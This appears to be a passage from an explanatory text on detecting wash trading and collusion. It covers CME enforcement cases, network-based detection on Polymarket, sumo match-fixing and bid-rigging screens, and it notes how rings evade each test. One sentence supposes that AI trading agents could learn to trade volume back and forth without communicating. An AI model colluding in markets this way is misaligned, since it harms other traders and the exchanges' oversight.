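Sometimes traders coordinate trades to commit a different offense, without paying each other. FX News Group's *CME Group suspends trader from access to trading floor* describes a case in which CME alleged that a man's orders had matched orders that he and his wife entered for accounts with a common owner. The purpose was to transfer positions and avoid margin calls, which are a broker's demands for more money to cover possible losses.

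An exchange can fine traders and suspend them from its own markets. The CFTC can seek a ban from every market it regulates, as it did with Bao. The CFTC thanked CME for helping with the Bao investigation, and in Motazedi's case the CFTC and CME announced their penalties on the same day. A case can take years. Bao traded in 2021, the CFTC filed its complaint in January 2024, and the court entered final judgment that August.

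An exchange can establish without a confession that a trader knew she was trading with herself, as a recent wash-trade case shows. A retail trader in Vietnam placed a large order in soybean futures and then traded against it with many one-contract orders at the same price. According to FX News Group's *CME Group suspends Vietnamese retail trader for five years* (2026), she had watched the large order in another tab of her trading app, which also sent her confirmations of both sides of each trade at the same time. CME charged her in August 2025. She did not file an answer, so in January 2026 the exchange treated the charge as admitted, and it later fined her $50,000.

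These cases are poor tests of whether the trading pattern alone would be enough to prove a charge, because nobody contested the evidence in a full hearing. Marcus and Motazedi settled, Bao lost by default, and the trader in Vietnam never answered the charge.

### How self-match prevention works

Exchanges can stop some wash trades before they happen. Suppose a firm runs two algorithms in the same market and attaches the same self-match identifier to both algorithms' orders. If one algorithm has an open offer to sell 10 contracts at $50 and the other bids $50 for 10, the exchange's software detects the shared identifier and blocks the trade.

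The software then cancels one of the orders. CME Group's *Wash Trades Prohibited* (2016), an older version of the notice, says the software originally canceled the waiting order and let the new one continue. CME then let customers choose which order to cancel. If the new bid survives, it can still trade with somebody else.

The protection is optional, so an owner who wants to make wash trades can leave it off. It does not work before the market opens, and orders entered then can still match at the opening. It also does not block trades that involve an *implied order*, which the exchange's software creates by combining other orders. For example, a trader might place a spread order to buy July wheat and sell December wheat. If the trader also offers July wheat separately, the software could match that offer with the July half of the spread order.

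CME presumes that such matches are unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. FX News Group's *CME Group fines, suspends trader for violating wash trades prohibition* describes a trader named Lam who entered a spread order and then an order in one of its two months, so that both orders traded for the same account. A CME Group panel found that Lam knew or should have known the purpose of the orders, and imposed a $50,000 fine and a 15-business-day suspension.

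Even perfect self-match prevention would not have stopped Bao and his cousin. It blocks trades between orders that carry the same identifier and come from accounts with a common owner, but the cousins had separate accounts at separate brokers. To block their trades, the exchange would have needed to know already that they were cooperating. Blocking any two accounts that often trade with each other would also cut customers off from the market makers they depend on.

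The rules cover more than the software detects. CME gives the example of three participants in a program that rewards trading volume. They buy from and sell to each other at similar prices and end with their original positions. If they know or have reason to know that their trades avoid competition or market risk, this is an *indirect wash trade*, even if they never made an agreement. That could matter for AI agents that learn to trade volume back and forth without communicating, although someone would still have to show what the agents or their operators knew.

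### When one firm's algorithms meet

Large trading firms often have several teams, each with its own algorithms, so one team's buy order may match another's sell order. CME does not treat the trade as a wash if the teams and their algorithms are independent, the orders have a genuine purpose, and neither team knows about the other's orders. The firm must be able to show this independence and must have policies that keep the teams from seeing each other's orders.

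CME is stricter if one person or team controls both algorithms. Even if the programs make their decisions independently, trades between them may violate Rule 534 if they happen on "more than an incidental basis". CME sets no numerical limit, but compares these trades with the algorithms' other activity and with the volume of the market. If more than a trivial number are likely, it expects the team to change its strategy or use self-match prevention.

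Comparing the count with what would happen by chance can help to interpret it. Suppose 100,000 contracts change hands in a day, and one of a team's algorithms buys 2,000 while the other sells 2,000. The second algorithm accounts for 2% of all sales, so if buyers and sellers were matched at random, the first would buy about 40 contracts from it. If it bought 400, the team would need to explain the difference. But if only 5,000 contracts changed hands that day, the second algorithm would account for 40% of sales, and the first would buy about 800 contracts from it by chance.

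Those 800 could all be accidental and still be too many for CME, because they make up 40% of each algorithm's trading. The exchange's standard is partly a duty to prevent accidents, so a violation would not show that anyone had tried to pass money. To look for a payment, an investigator would also need to check from the prices whether one algorithm kept losing to the other.

Two teams might also use copies of the same AI model. Copies that make similar choices will usually be on the same side of the market, and two buyers cannot trade with each other. If the two agents kept trading with each other, similar reasoning would therefore be a poor explanation.

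## Finding closed groups of accounts in trading records

Bao and his cousin used one account each, so an exchange could see the whole scheme by comparing two records. Someone with a thousand accounts can spread the same trades across them so that no two accounts trade with each other more than once. Finding such a group requires records of who traded with whom, which most exchanges keep private.

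Polymarket, a large prediction market, is an exception. Its users trade shares in questions such as whether a team will win a championship. A Yes share pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, and a No share does the reverse. A public blockchain (a shared ledger anyone can read) records the price and size of every trade and the addresses of the two wallets (accounts) involved. The addresses don't reveal who owns the wallets.

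*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 67.7 million trades on Polymarket from November 2022 to October 2025. Polymarket did not check users' identities or charge trading fees then, so one person could open thousands of wallets and trade between them almost for free. Many users also hoped that the company would give a new digital token to its most active traders. Most of the groups in the data were therefore probably faking activity rather than paying each other, but both kinds of group trade mainly among themselves.

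### Tests that don't need account names

Outside investigators who can't see traders' identities have to look for unusual patterns in the trades. Sirolly and colleagues describe tests by Cong and colleagues (2023), who compared trade sizes on regulated and unregulated exchanges. One test uses *Benford's law*, the tendency of numbers in many naturally occurring datasets to start with 1 about 30% of the time and with 9 about 5%. The other tests check whether trades cluster at certain sizes and how common very large trades are. A program that invents trade sizes may not reproduce these patterns. From the differences between the exchanges, Cong and colleagues estimated that wash trading averaged more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated exchanges.

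That estimate assumes that honest traders choose similar trade sizes on both kinds of exchange. Honest programs that split large orders into odd amounts could also distort the digit patterns. More importantly for detecting payments, the tests cannot identify which accounts are involved. *Detecting unusual trading patterns on cryptocurrency exchanges by means of complexity measures* (2026) has the same limit, because it checks whether a market as a whole looks normal and does not try to identify individual wash trades.

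### Pairs, loops and chains

If the records do identify accounts, the simplest test is to look for trades with the same account on both sides. Sirolly and colleagues cite a study of leaked records from Mt. Gox, a defunct bitcoin exchange, where these self-trades made up 1.4% of volume between 2011 and 2013. A self-trade is very strong evidence, but a wash trader can avoid it by opening a second account, and Polymarket has blocked self-trades since April 2023. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, started with 588 million Polymarket trades and removed only 905 because they were self-trades or had incomplete records.

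The next test looks for pairs of accounts that repeatedly reverse their trades with each other. In a market on the margin of a Republican victory in Pennsylvania, wallets named MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 No shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour. Each pass added about $7,200 to the market's volume.

MAY176 then placed an order to buy the shares back, but an outside trader filled it before MAY175 could, apparently by accident. Both wallets now held 7,291 No shares. MAY175 got rid of its shares in a trade with a third wallet, MAY20, while MAY176 sold to the open market. A test that requires every position to return to its starting point within the group can miss the trades around such an interruption.

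Three accounts can avoid the pair test by trading in a loop, in which A sells to B, B sells to C and C sells back to A. Victor and Weintraud (2021) designed a test for loops of any size. It first looks for groups in which shares can travel from any member to any other, and keeps the groups that appear unusually often. Within each group, it then searches for sets of trades that leave every member's position almost unchanged. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) reports that Victor and Weintraud found wash trades made up as much as 35% of token volume on some exchanges.

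A chain of accounts can get around this test too. In a market about US job growth, one wallet bought 95 No shares from an outsider and sold them to a second wallet, which sold them to a third. The chain included 985 trades, and the last wallet sold the shares back to the market a day after the first purchase. The trades generated roughly $92,000 in volume from shares worth about $94.

This chain used only 16 wallets, so the shares must have returned to the same wallets many times, and a loop test could still find parts of it. But if the owner had used a new wallet for every step, each wallet would have bought once, sold once and ended with no shares, and the test would have found no loop.

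Another quick check is to measure how concentrated an account's trading is. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used a standard index that squares the share of an account's volume that went to each counterparty and adds up the results. An account scores 1 if it has one counterparty, 0.5 if it splits its volume evenly between two, and 0.1 if it splits it evenly among ten. They excluded purchases by wallets that scored 0.5 or more. These were 17.7% of all wallets but accounted for only 3.9% of the money that buyers paid.

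Excluding those purchases makes sense in a study of average returns, since being too strict loses little data. The index is poor evidence against a particular wallet because any newcomer who has made only one trade scores 1. A large group can also evade it, because a wallet that trades evenly with 500 others scores 0.002 even if one person owns them all.

### Scoring accounts by the company they keep

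Sirolly and colleagues use a three-step method to look for wallets that rarely keep what they buy and trade mostly with other wallets like themselves.

Each wallet's initial score is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed its position at least once. A position counts as closed if it falls by at least 99.5% from its peak, which allows for wallets that leave a handful of shares unsold. A wallet that trades 900 shares in markets where it closes its position and 100 in a market where it holds to the end starts at 0.9. Because the score is weighted by volume, a wash trader can't lower it much by placing a few tiny bets in other markets.

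A high initial score proves little by itself, because day traders and market makers close their positions all the time. The volume-weighted average on Polymarket was 0.747.

The second step therefore blends each wallet's initial score with the scores of its counterparties and repeats this until the numbers settle. The final scores satisfy

*x* = ½(*x*⁰ + *Bx*),

where *x*⁰ is the list of initial scores, *x* is the list of final scores, and *B* contains the share of each wallet's volume that went to each counterparty. A wallet's final score is thus half its own initial score and half the average of its counterparties' final scores.

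Suppose two accounts start with a score of 1 and trade only with each other. Each account's new score is ½(1 + 1) = 1, so their scores never fall. Now suppose a market maker starts at 0.9 and trades only with ordinary holders, who start at 0.1 and trade only with the market maker.

| Round | Market maker | Ordinary holders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
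| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Final | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The scores overshoot and come back, by half as much each time. Their final values satisfy *m* = ½(0.9 + *h*) and *h* = ½(0.1 + *m*), where *m* is the market maker's score and *h* is the holders' score. Solving these gives *m* = 0.63 and *h* = 0.37. The market maker's score is now well below the wash traders', although it started almost level with them. On the real data, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

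A little honest trading does not hide a wash trader. If the two accounts that started at 1 do 5% of their trading with strangers who score 0.5, their final score is still 0.98. Even if they do half of their trading with strangers, their score only falls to 0.83.

However, the method relies on honest traders leaving some positions open. If every account closed all its positions, they would all start at 1 and stay there. A market of honest programs that sell everything by the end of the day would therefore look like a single ring.

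In the third step, the method chooses a cutoff for each market and flags a trade if both wallets score at least that high. It tries cutoffs between 0.8 and 0.99 and measures each one's *spillover*, which is the share of the suspected wallets' volume that they traded with everyone else. It picks the cutoff with the smallest spillover, treating all values below 0.1% as equally good. If the spillover is above 10% at every cutoff, it flags no trades in that market.

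In the Pennsylvania market, 32.5% of the 453 wallets started with a score of at least 0.9. After three rounds, only five wallets still scored that high and had a counterparty that did too. The method set a cutoff of 0.915, which gave a spillover of 2.2% and flagged 56.8% of the shares traded, nearly all of which were traded by the three MAY wallets. A cutoff of 0.998 would have kept MAY175 but dropped its main partner, MAY176, raising the spillover to 97.8%.

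### What the method found on Polymarket

The method flagged 24.2% of all shares traded over the three years. For 14% of the 1.26 million wallets, it flagged more than half the volume. The flagged share peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. In an email quoted in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds* (Beyoud, 2025), Sirolly linked the peaks in wash trading to rumors about the token.

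The flagged share was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets, 12% in politics and 3% in crypto. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades.

These percentages count shares rather than dollars. The difference is large because the cheapest way to inflate share volume is to trade shares that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares for $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of that share volume. Such shares would be of little use for passing money, because very little money changes hands per share even at a terrible price.

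The results can't be checked against a list of confirmed wash traders because none exists, and Beyoud reports that the researchers called their figures estimates. The total also depends on the cutoff. The method flags 18.0% of volume with a single cutoff of 0.99 for every market, and 29.2% with a cutoff of 0.9. Sirolly and colleagues set two of the other limits partly by checking whether the method picked out groups that looked obviously strange in diagrams of the trading.

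Direct transfers between wallets provide some independent evidence. A wallet called fengchu sent about $5,000 each to six others in October 2024, and Sirolly and colleagues traced the money onward through a network of 1,028 wallets. These wallets traded shares worth $407 million and lost a combined $511. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network without using the transfer records.

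Timing supports the same conclusion, although it wasn't used to calculate the scores either. Among wallets that closed at least one position, 44% of those scoring 0.9 or more typically closed their positions in less than a minute, compared with 6% of those scoring below 0.8.

### Groups that the method missed

Sirolly and colleagues also compared their method with Victor and Weintraud's loop test on groups of wallets they had identified from transfers, names and trading habits. The percentages are the share of trading within each group that each method flagged.

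| Group | Wallets | Combined profit or loss | Network scores | Loop test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAY | 200 | −$58 | 100% | 89.4% |
| Lander | 109,142 | −$64,160 | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | +$1,347 | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | +$1,469 | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | −$2,419 | 0.0% | 30.0% |

The network scores did much better on Lander, the largest group, whose owner spread the trades over more than 100,000 wallets. Across all of Polymarket, the scores flagged 80.5% of the volume that the loop test flagged, while the loop test flagged only 26.5% of the volume that the scores flagged. But some of the groups are an easy test for the scores, because the researchers found them partly by adding wallets that traded almost exclusively with existing members, which is close to what the scores measure.

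The TwoTrade wallets traded in triangles, with one central wallet in many of them. Each outer wallet made only two trades. When someone failed to complete a triangle, an outer wallet could be left holding its shares until the market closed, so it started with a score of 0. Those zeros lowered the central wallet's score, which lowered the scores of all the others. Many ended up between 0.8 and 0.9, just too low for the method to flag.

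The method missed the monasa group completely. The group's central wallet, also called monasa, bought about 15,000 shares in a market about the next German government. It then sold 12,000 of them to three other wallets, bought them back and repeated this 280 times with three new wallets each time, always keeping at least 3,000 shares. Sirolly and colleagues cite this reserve as an example of how a wallet can avoid closing its position. The reserve may not fully explain why the method missed the group, because monasa eventually sold all its shares over nine days, which should count as closing the position under their definition.

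A result of zero for a whole market can also be misleading, because it means only that the method couldn't separate a closed group from the other traders. The method flagged nothing in the three largest markets, including those on whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election, because every cutoff left too much spillover. Sirolly and colleagues contrast this with an estimate by the research firm Chaos Labs that about a third of the trading in the presidential market was likely wash trading, reported in *Election betting site Polymarket gives Trump a 67% chance of winning* (Schwartz, 2024).

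### Why other studies report lower figures

In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) applied a much narrower rule to 600 Polymarket markets. The rule flags a trade if the same wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets trade and then trade again within 128 blocks (about four minutes) with the *maker*, whose order was waiting, and the *taker*, who accepted it, swapped. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) used Sirolly and colleagues' network method to clean their data before studying how well prices predict events.

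| Study | Rule | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubach | Self-trades and quick reversals | 600 markets over 28 days in early 2026 | 0.97% of trading in the median market, 22.2% at most |
| Fan and colleagues | Network scores and self-trades | Markets in their study, mainly on geopolitical conflicts, up to September 2026 | 13.8% of shares |
| Sirolly and colleagues | Network scores | All markets, November 2022 to October 2025 | 24.2% of shares |

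The rule explains part of the gap. Dubach calls his figure a lower bound because the rule ignores larger groups. Sirolly and colleagues ran a similar test on their own data, counting pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions against each other within three minutes. This test flagged 7.5% of all shares traded, less than a third of what the network scores flagged.

The median share across markets also differs from the share of total volume. The network method flagged trades in fewer than 10% of markets, so the median wash-trading share in that study was zero, lower than Dubach's median of 0.97%.

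The studies also cover different periods and subjects. More than half of Dubach's markets were about crypto, the category with the lowest flagged share in the earlier study. Fan and colleagues calculated the scores using only the markets they were studying, so they had less information about each wallet's behavior elsewhere. Sirolly and colleagues use all markets because two honest traders may happen to open and close positions against each other in one thin market but are unlikely to do so everywhere they trade.

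Dubach's rule would be a poor way to look for money passes. In both wheat trades, Bao's order was waiting and his cousin accepted it. Because they never switched maker and taker roles, the rule would have missed the round trip, even though they completed it in about two minutes.

### Payments that leave positions open

A wallet in the Fantasy group called Mazric made a trade of a kind that the network scores are not built to find. Before a baseball game between the Mets and the Yankees, Mazric and another wallet in the group, Therzia, took opposite sides of a bet on 33,970 shares. Mazric paid 56 cents a share and Therzia paid 44 cents. Both held their shares until the game was over. Mazric won, so it gained

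33,970 × $0.44 = $14,947,

and Therzia lost the same amount.

The method flagged most of the Fantasy group's trading because its wallets usually closed their positions. For example, Mazric took opposite sides with the wallet Lanze on 30,128 shares and reversed all but three of them about 70 minutes later. If Mazric and Therzia had only made bets like the one on the baseball game, and only with each other, both would have started with a score of 0 and stayed there, since ½(0 + 0) = 0. Two long-term investors who never sell would get the same score.

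The bet was probably not a payment to Mazric. If 56 cents was the right price, Mazric had a 56% chance of winning $14,947 and a 44% chance of losing $19,023, which averages out to zero. Like the two accomplices at roulette, the pair could not choose which of them would win, and if one person owned both accounts, it made no difference to that person which one did.

The same trade at a bad price would be a payment. Suppose a Yes share is worth 90 cents, but the recipient buys 10,000 of them at 60 cents while the payer buys the matching No shares at 40 cents. The recipient gains 30 cents a share on average, or $3,000 in total, and neither account has to close its position. As with Bao's wheat trades, this works only in a market where nobody else is offering a better price.

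To find such payments, an investigator has to measure how profit flows between accounts. If an account buys *q* shares at price *p* when their fair value is *v*, the trade moves

*q*(*v* − *p*)

from the seller to the buyer. Adding this up over all the trades between two accounts shows who has been paying whom. Fan and colleagues use a similar formula for each trader's profit, with the final payout in place of the fair value. The final payout is easier to find but includes luck. By that measure, Therzia paid Mazric $14,947, whereas at a fair price of 56 cents the trade moved nothing.

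A group's total profit can be small even when large sums move between its members. The 514 Fantasy wallets made a combined $1,347, but the average wallet gained or lost $17,134. Since 99.8% of their trading was with each other, nearly all of the money they gained or lost must have moved between members.

A record of profit flows would also have revealed the monasa group, which the network scores missed. In each round, monasa sold 4,000 shares to each of three wallets at 0.2 cents and bought them back at 0.1 cents, so each wallet lost $4. If the prices stayed the same for all 280 rounds, 840 wallets lost a total of $3,360 to monasa. These trades have the form of a money pass, although the 840 wallets probably belonged to monasa's owner, since they were all created within 18 minutes.

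As on futures exchanges, the account that keeps gaining may be an honest market maker. In a market on whether the San Jose Sharks would win the 2025 Stanley Cup, 3,866 wallets bought shares at 99.6 cents and sold them at 99.5 cents. They were probably inflating their trading volume, and the money they lost went to 12 wallets that appeared to be ordinary market makers.

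## Testing whether losses occur when they help a partner: sumo and auctions

An investigator can also look for deliberate losses without judging any single play, by comparing contests in which a loss would help the opponent a great deal with similar contests in which it would help very little. If a player loses unusually often when the opponent has most to gain, skill alone doesn't explain the pattern. This test doesn't require a fair price or a value function, but the investigator has to know what each side stood to gain.

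Sumo wrestling makes it easy to test whether losses occur when they help a partner. In a top-level tournament, each wrestler fights 15 bouts. He rises in the official ranking, which determines pay and privileges, if he wins at least eight, and drops if he wins fewer.

### The eighth win

*Winning Isn't Everything* (Duggan and Levitt, 2002) finds that a wrestler's eighth win moves him up about 11 places in the rankings, while any other win moves him up about three. It estimates that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year, so the eighth win is worth about $33,000 and any other win about $9,000.

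Suppose Kenji enters the last day with seven wins and seven losses, and his opponent Taro already has eight wins. If Taro loses, he gives up about $9,000 and Kenji gains about $33,000, so together they are about $24,000 better off. Taro therefore has a reason to sell the bout.

Duggan and Levitt examined almost every top-level sumo bout from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts. If all wrestlers were equally good and every bout were honest, 19.6% of wrestlers would finish a tournament with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%.

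A wrestler is *on the margin* if he could still either reach eight wins or fall short. On the last day, wrestlers on the margin won about 75% of their bouts against opponents who were not, instead of the expected 50%. If the seller always loses a fixed bout and honest bouts are coin tosses, the win rate's excess over 50% is half the share of bouts that were fixed.

| Day of the tournament | Extra wins on the margin (percentage points) | Share of these bouts fixed, if fixing explains all the extra wins |
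|---|---|---|
| 11 | No clear effect | |
| 12 | 5 | 10% |
| 13 | 11 | 22% |
| 14 | 15 | 28% |
| 15 | 25 | 50% |

Even on the last day, a win by someone in Kenji's position is poor evidence against him. Out of 100 such bouts, 50 would be fixed. Wrestlers in his position would win all of those and 25 of the other 50 honestly, so one in three winners would be innocent.

### Extra effort or a favor?

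An innocent explanation is that Kenji tries harder because he has more to gain. Duggan and Levitt tested this by looking at later bouts between the same two wrestlers. The table covers pairs who met in the last three days of a tournament when one of them was on the margin. It shows, in percentage points, how much that wrestler's chance of winning differed from his chance in the pair's earlier bouts.

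| Bout | All wrestlers on the margin | Those who won the bout on the margin | Those who lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two bouts before | −0.2 | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| The bout on the margin | +15.1 | | |
| Next meeting | −7.3 | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| Second meeting after | −0.2 | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Wrestlers who had won on the margin did about 10 points worse at the next meeting than in the bouts around it, and then recovered. Those who had lost on the margin did not show this dip. A debt would explain the pattern, since Kenji owes Taro a bout only if Taro let him win. Extra effort can't explain it, because trying hard in one tournament gives Kenji no reason to lose to Taro in the next.

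In the data as a whole, wrestlers who lose to an opponent don't tend to beat that opponent next time. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that Taro might want revenge and prepare especially well for the rematch. Even when both wrestlers were on the margin, so that the loser had most to resent and neither had a reason to sell the match, the winner did no worse at the next meeting.

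The repayment looks incomplete. Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers return about two-thirds of the extra wins at the next meeting, though their averages for all wrestlers on the margin (15 points gained, 7 lost) suggest closer to half. Either way, that is too little to make up for what Taro gave up, so they suspect that some wrestlers also paid cash, though they found no direct evidence of it.

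Former wrestlers made public allegations of match-fixing in 1996 and again around the end of 1999. In the three tournaments most exposed to the media coverage, wrestlers on the margin lost their usual advantage and won no more often than chance would predict. Three tournaments is a small sample, but the change is hard to explain by effort, because honest wrestlers would have had just as much reason to try hard while journalists were watching.

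The advantage also disappeared when the opponent was competing for one of the tournament's special prizes. Duggan and Levitt interpret this as the opponent refusing to sell the match. This is weaker evidence than the reversal, because an opponent with a prize at stake would try harder even if no matches were for sale.

Stables, the training houses where wrestlers live, seem to have traded some favors. When wrestlers on the margin won 10 percentage points more often than usual in other bouts between two stables, the next wrestler on the margin in a bout between those stables was 3 percentage points more likely to win. Effort would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a stable that is good at winning important bouts should also be good at resisting opponents who need a win. However, wrestlers who met more often should have found it easier to trade favors, and the number of recent meetings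 made no measurable difference.

Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the "corrupt" wrestlers met, the one who needed the win won 26 percentage points more often than usual. In bouts involving a "clean" wrestler, the win rate did not change significantly, whichever of the two needed the win. When neither wrestler had been named, the increase was still 18 percentage points, which suggests the list of 29 was far from complete.

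### How fixers could hide

Wrestlers who knew about the reversal test could pay in cash, delay the return bout, or have a stablemate lose it instead. These methods would hide the repayment but not the extra wins, because the eighth win is the reason to fix the bout. Duggan and Levitt's estimate for the last day has a standard error of about 2 points. To keep the extra wins below two standard errors, or about 4 points, over those eleven years, the wrestlers would have had to fix fewer than one such bout in 12 instead of one in two.

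Fixing by a single pair of wrestlers would be much harder to detect. The two may meet only a few times with one of them on the margin, and four bouts are too few to tell a 75% win rate from a 50% one. The study pools hundreds of wrestlers, so it can establish that fixing was common without establishing who did it.

Other contests have similar thresholds. In a poker tournament that pays the top 100 players, finishing 100th is worth much more than finishing 101st. An investigator could check whether a player folds unusually often to one opponent who is about to reach a paid place. Honest players also change their strategy at that point, so the investigator would need to compare how the player treats other opponents in the same position and check whether the favored opponent later returns the favor.

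### Losing bids that don't follow costs

In an auction for a public contract, a bid that is meant to lose is called a cover bid. Every auction has losers, so a test for collusion has to check whether their bids look like those of firms that wanted to win.

Honest bids tend to rise with a firm's costs. In the example below, three firms bid to resurface a road, and the firms farther away pay more to move their equipment there.

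| Firm | Distance | Cost | Honest bid | Bid if the ring chooses Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 5 miles | $450,000 | $480,000 | $545,000 |
| Middle | 20 miles | $465,000 | $495,000 | $540,000 |
| Far | 40 miles | $485,000 | $515,000 | $530,000 |

If the firms compete, Near wins at $480,000. If they have agreed that it is Far's turn, the cheaper firms must bid more than Far, and the buyer pays an extra $50,000. A single win by Far is weak evidence of collusion, since Near's crews may be busy elsewhere. But over many contracts, honest bids should rise and fall with costs, whereas a cover bid, which is meant to lose, only has to be higher than the chosen winner's.

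In 1993, Robert Porter and Douglas Zona studied bids for state highway contracts. According to Duggan and Levitt, they found evidence that construction companies had met before the auction, chosen a serious bidder and arranged for the others to bid higher. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, add that Porter and Zona found statistical differences between the bids of suspected ring members and those of other firms. Such comparisons are limited because investigators rarely know everything that affects a firm's costs, such as whether it owns a quarry next to the road.

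A ring could pass this test by adding $50,000 to each honest bid, giving $530,000, $545,000 and $565,000. It would keep its high price, but Near would win. Since the ring could no longer choose Far as the winner, it would have to wait for a road closer to Far or pay Far in some other way.

### The same firm wins the rerun

Japan's national government has often kept its *reserve price*, the most it will pay, secret from bidders. If every bid is above that price, officials announce the lowest bid and the firms bid again, about half an hour later according to Kawai and Nakabayashi (2014).

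Suppose the reserve price is $500,000 and firms A, B and C bid $520,000, $521,000 and $522,000. All three have to cut their bids. B was only $1,000 behind A and now knows A's bid, so if the firms are competing, B should overtake A about half the time.

*Collusion in Public Procurement* (Chassang and Kawai, 2025) reports that in data from 2003 to 2005, the firm with the lowest first bid was also lowest in the rerun more than 95% of the time, even when the two lowest first bids were almost tied. If each close rerun were a coin toss, the firm with the lowest first bid would stay lowest in at least 19 of 20 reruns only about once in 50,000 sets of 20.

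A could stay ahead without colluding if its costs were much lower, but such a large advantage should seldom produce a near-tie in the first round. Cost differences should also help keep the second and third firms, B and C, in order, yet those two swapped places about half the time. This makes sense if B and C had agreed only to bid above A and didn't care which of them came second.

Kawai and Nakabayashi (2022), in *Detecting Large-Scale Collusion in Procurement Auctions*, applied tests based on these reruns to about 42,000 auctions worth about $40 billion in total. They identified more than 1,000 firms whose bidding was inconsistent with competition. Those firms had won about 15,000 projects, or 37% of the total.

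The ring could escape this test by letting B win some of the reruns, but then the contract would go to the wrong firm and A would want compensation. It could also bid below the likely reserve price from the start and accept less money. Or B and C could keep their first bids well above A's, leaving no near-ties to examine.

### Missing bids just above the winner

Large gaps between the winner and everyone else are themselves suspicious. Chassang and colleagues measure each firm's margin as

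(own bid − lowest bid by any other firm) / reserve price.

If the reserve price is $500,000 and the bids are $480,000, $495,000 and $500,000, the winner's margin is −3% and the losers' margins are +3% and +4%. The winner could have charged $14,000 more and still won. A firm can't see its rivals' sealed bids, so an honest firm will sometimes underbid by this much. But these auctions publish all bids afterward, so a firm that keeps winning by wide margins should learn to ask for more.

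An honest firm should not be able to raise its bids by 1% and lose fewer than about 1% of its contracts. If it could, it would collect at least as much money for less work, whatever its costs were. Firms could have done this in parts of the Japanese data, which covered 7,111 city auctions and 78,272 national ones, because so few losing bids were just above the winning ones.

A firm could also have won more than four times as often, in both sets of auctions, by lowering its bids by 2%. An honest firm would turn that down only if its profit margin were very small, whereas the losers in a ring would turn it down because they have agreed not to undercut the winner.

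Chassang and colleagues checked several innocent explanations for the gap. If firms were rounding their bids, the gap should appear at every price level, but it was much smaller among bids below 80% of the reserve price. The gap disappeared when they removed each auction's winning bid and measured from the second-lowest instead. Later renegotiation didn't explain the gap either, because it remained in auctions where the price had not changed.

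The strongest support comes from four groups of firms that Japan's competition authority investigated. In three of them, which made electric traffic signs, bridge structures and floodgates, the gap disappeared after the investigation began. It remained among the fourth group, suppliers of prestressed concrete, who at first denied the charges and seem to have kept colluding for some time.

The test assumes that winning today doesn't change a firm's future costs. A new firm that needs experience might bid lower than necessary to be sure of winning, which would leave the same kind of gap.

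A ring that knows about the test can fill the gap by having the losers bid just above the winner. This raises the risk that a small mistake gives the contract to the wrong firm. It also creates near-ties, which other tests need.

### Taking turns

Some rings reward cover bids through *bid rotation*, in which members take turns winning. Others let each firm keep its existing customers.

Honest firms can produce both patterns. A firm that has just won a large contract may bid higher on the next one because it has no spare crews. A firm that already serves a customer (the *incumbent*) may know the job better and do it more cheaply. An investigator who only counts whose turn it was can mistake honest bidding for collusion.

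*Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) deals with this by comparing firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. An honest incumbent's bid already reflects its lower costs. When two honest bids are almost equal, either firm could have won, so incumbents should be about as common among the narrow losers as among the narrow winners.

School milk auctions in Ohio are a good check because, during most of the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati had an agreement to let incumbents keep their school districts. In a chart by Chassang and Kawai, roughly 80% of narrow winners in the Cincinnati area were incumbents, compared with about 20% of narrow losers. Elsewhere in Ohio the figures were about 50% and 43%, and the test did not reject competition.

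For contracts without an incumbent, the test compares how many projects narrow winners and narrow losers had won in the previous 90 days. In Japanese public works auctions, narrow winners had won slightly fewer projects than usual, while narrow losers had not. Firms that took turns winning would produce this pattern. An investigator could run the same check on sellers in the double-auction experiments with language models if the records contained enough near-ties.

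Failing to find collusion does not prove that bidders competed. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto (2022), in *A Study of Bid-rigging in Procurement Auctions*, tested data from Indonesia, Georgia, Mongolia, Malta and California, and could reject competition only in Indonesia, where they estimate that at least 5% of electronic auctions were noncompetitive. Any rings elsewhere may have used methods the test doesn't detect, or the records may have held too few close bids to reveal them.

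The test relies on those close bids, so a ring can evade it by keeping its cover bids far from the winning bid. Doing so recreates the gap that Chassang and colleagues look for.

### What firms did when they learned of the test

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transportation awards contracts to the firm with the highest score, which is a quality rating divided by the price. The ratings are partly subjective, so a bidding ring can't be sure how officials will rate each proposal. This makes it harder for the ring's members to lose to the firm they chose to win. Chassang and Kawai report that winning prices fell when the ministry introduced this system, although they would have expected prices to rise if the firms had been competing.

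Rings can still operate under these rules. Suppose the ring's chosen winner has a rating of 110 and asks for $1 million, while a better firm in the ring has a rating of 130. To lose, the better firm must ask for more than about $1.18 million. If it asks for $1.19 million, its score is 109.2 against the winner's 110, so the two nearly tie even though the loser's price is 19% higher. Among honest firms with nearly equal scores, winners and losers should ask for the same price on average.

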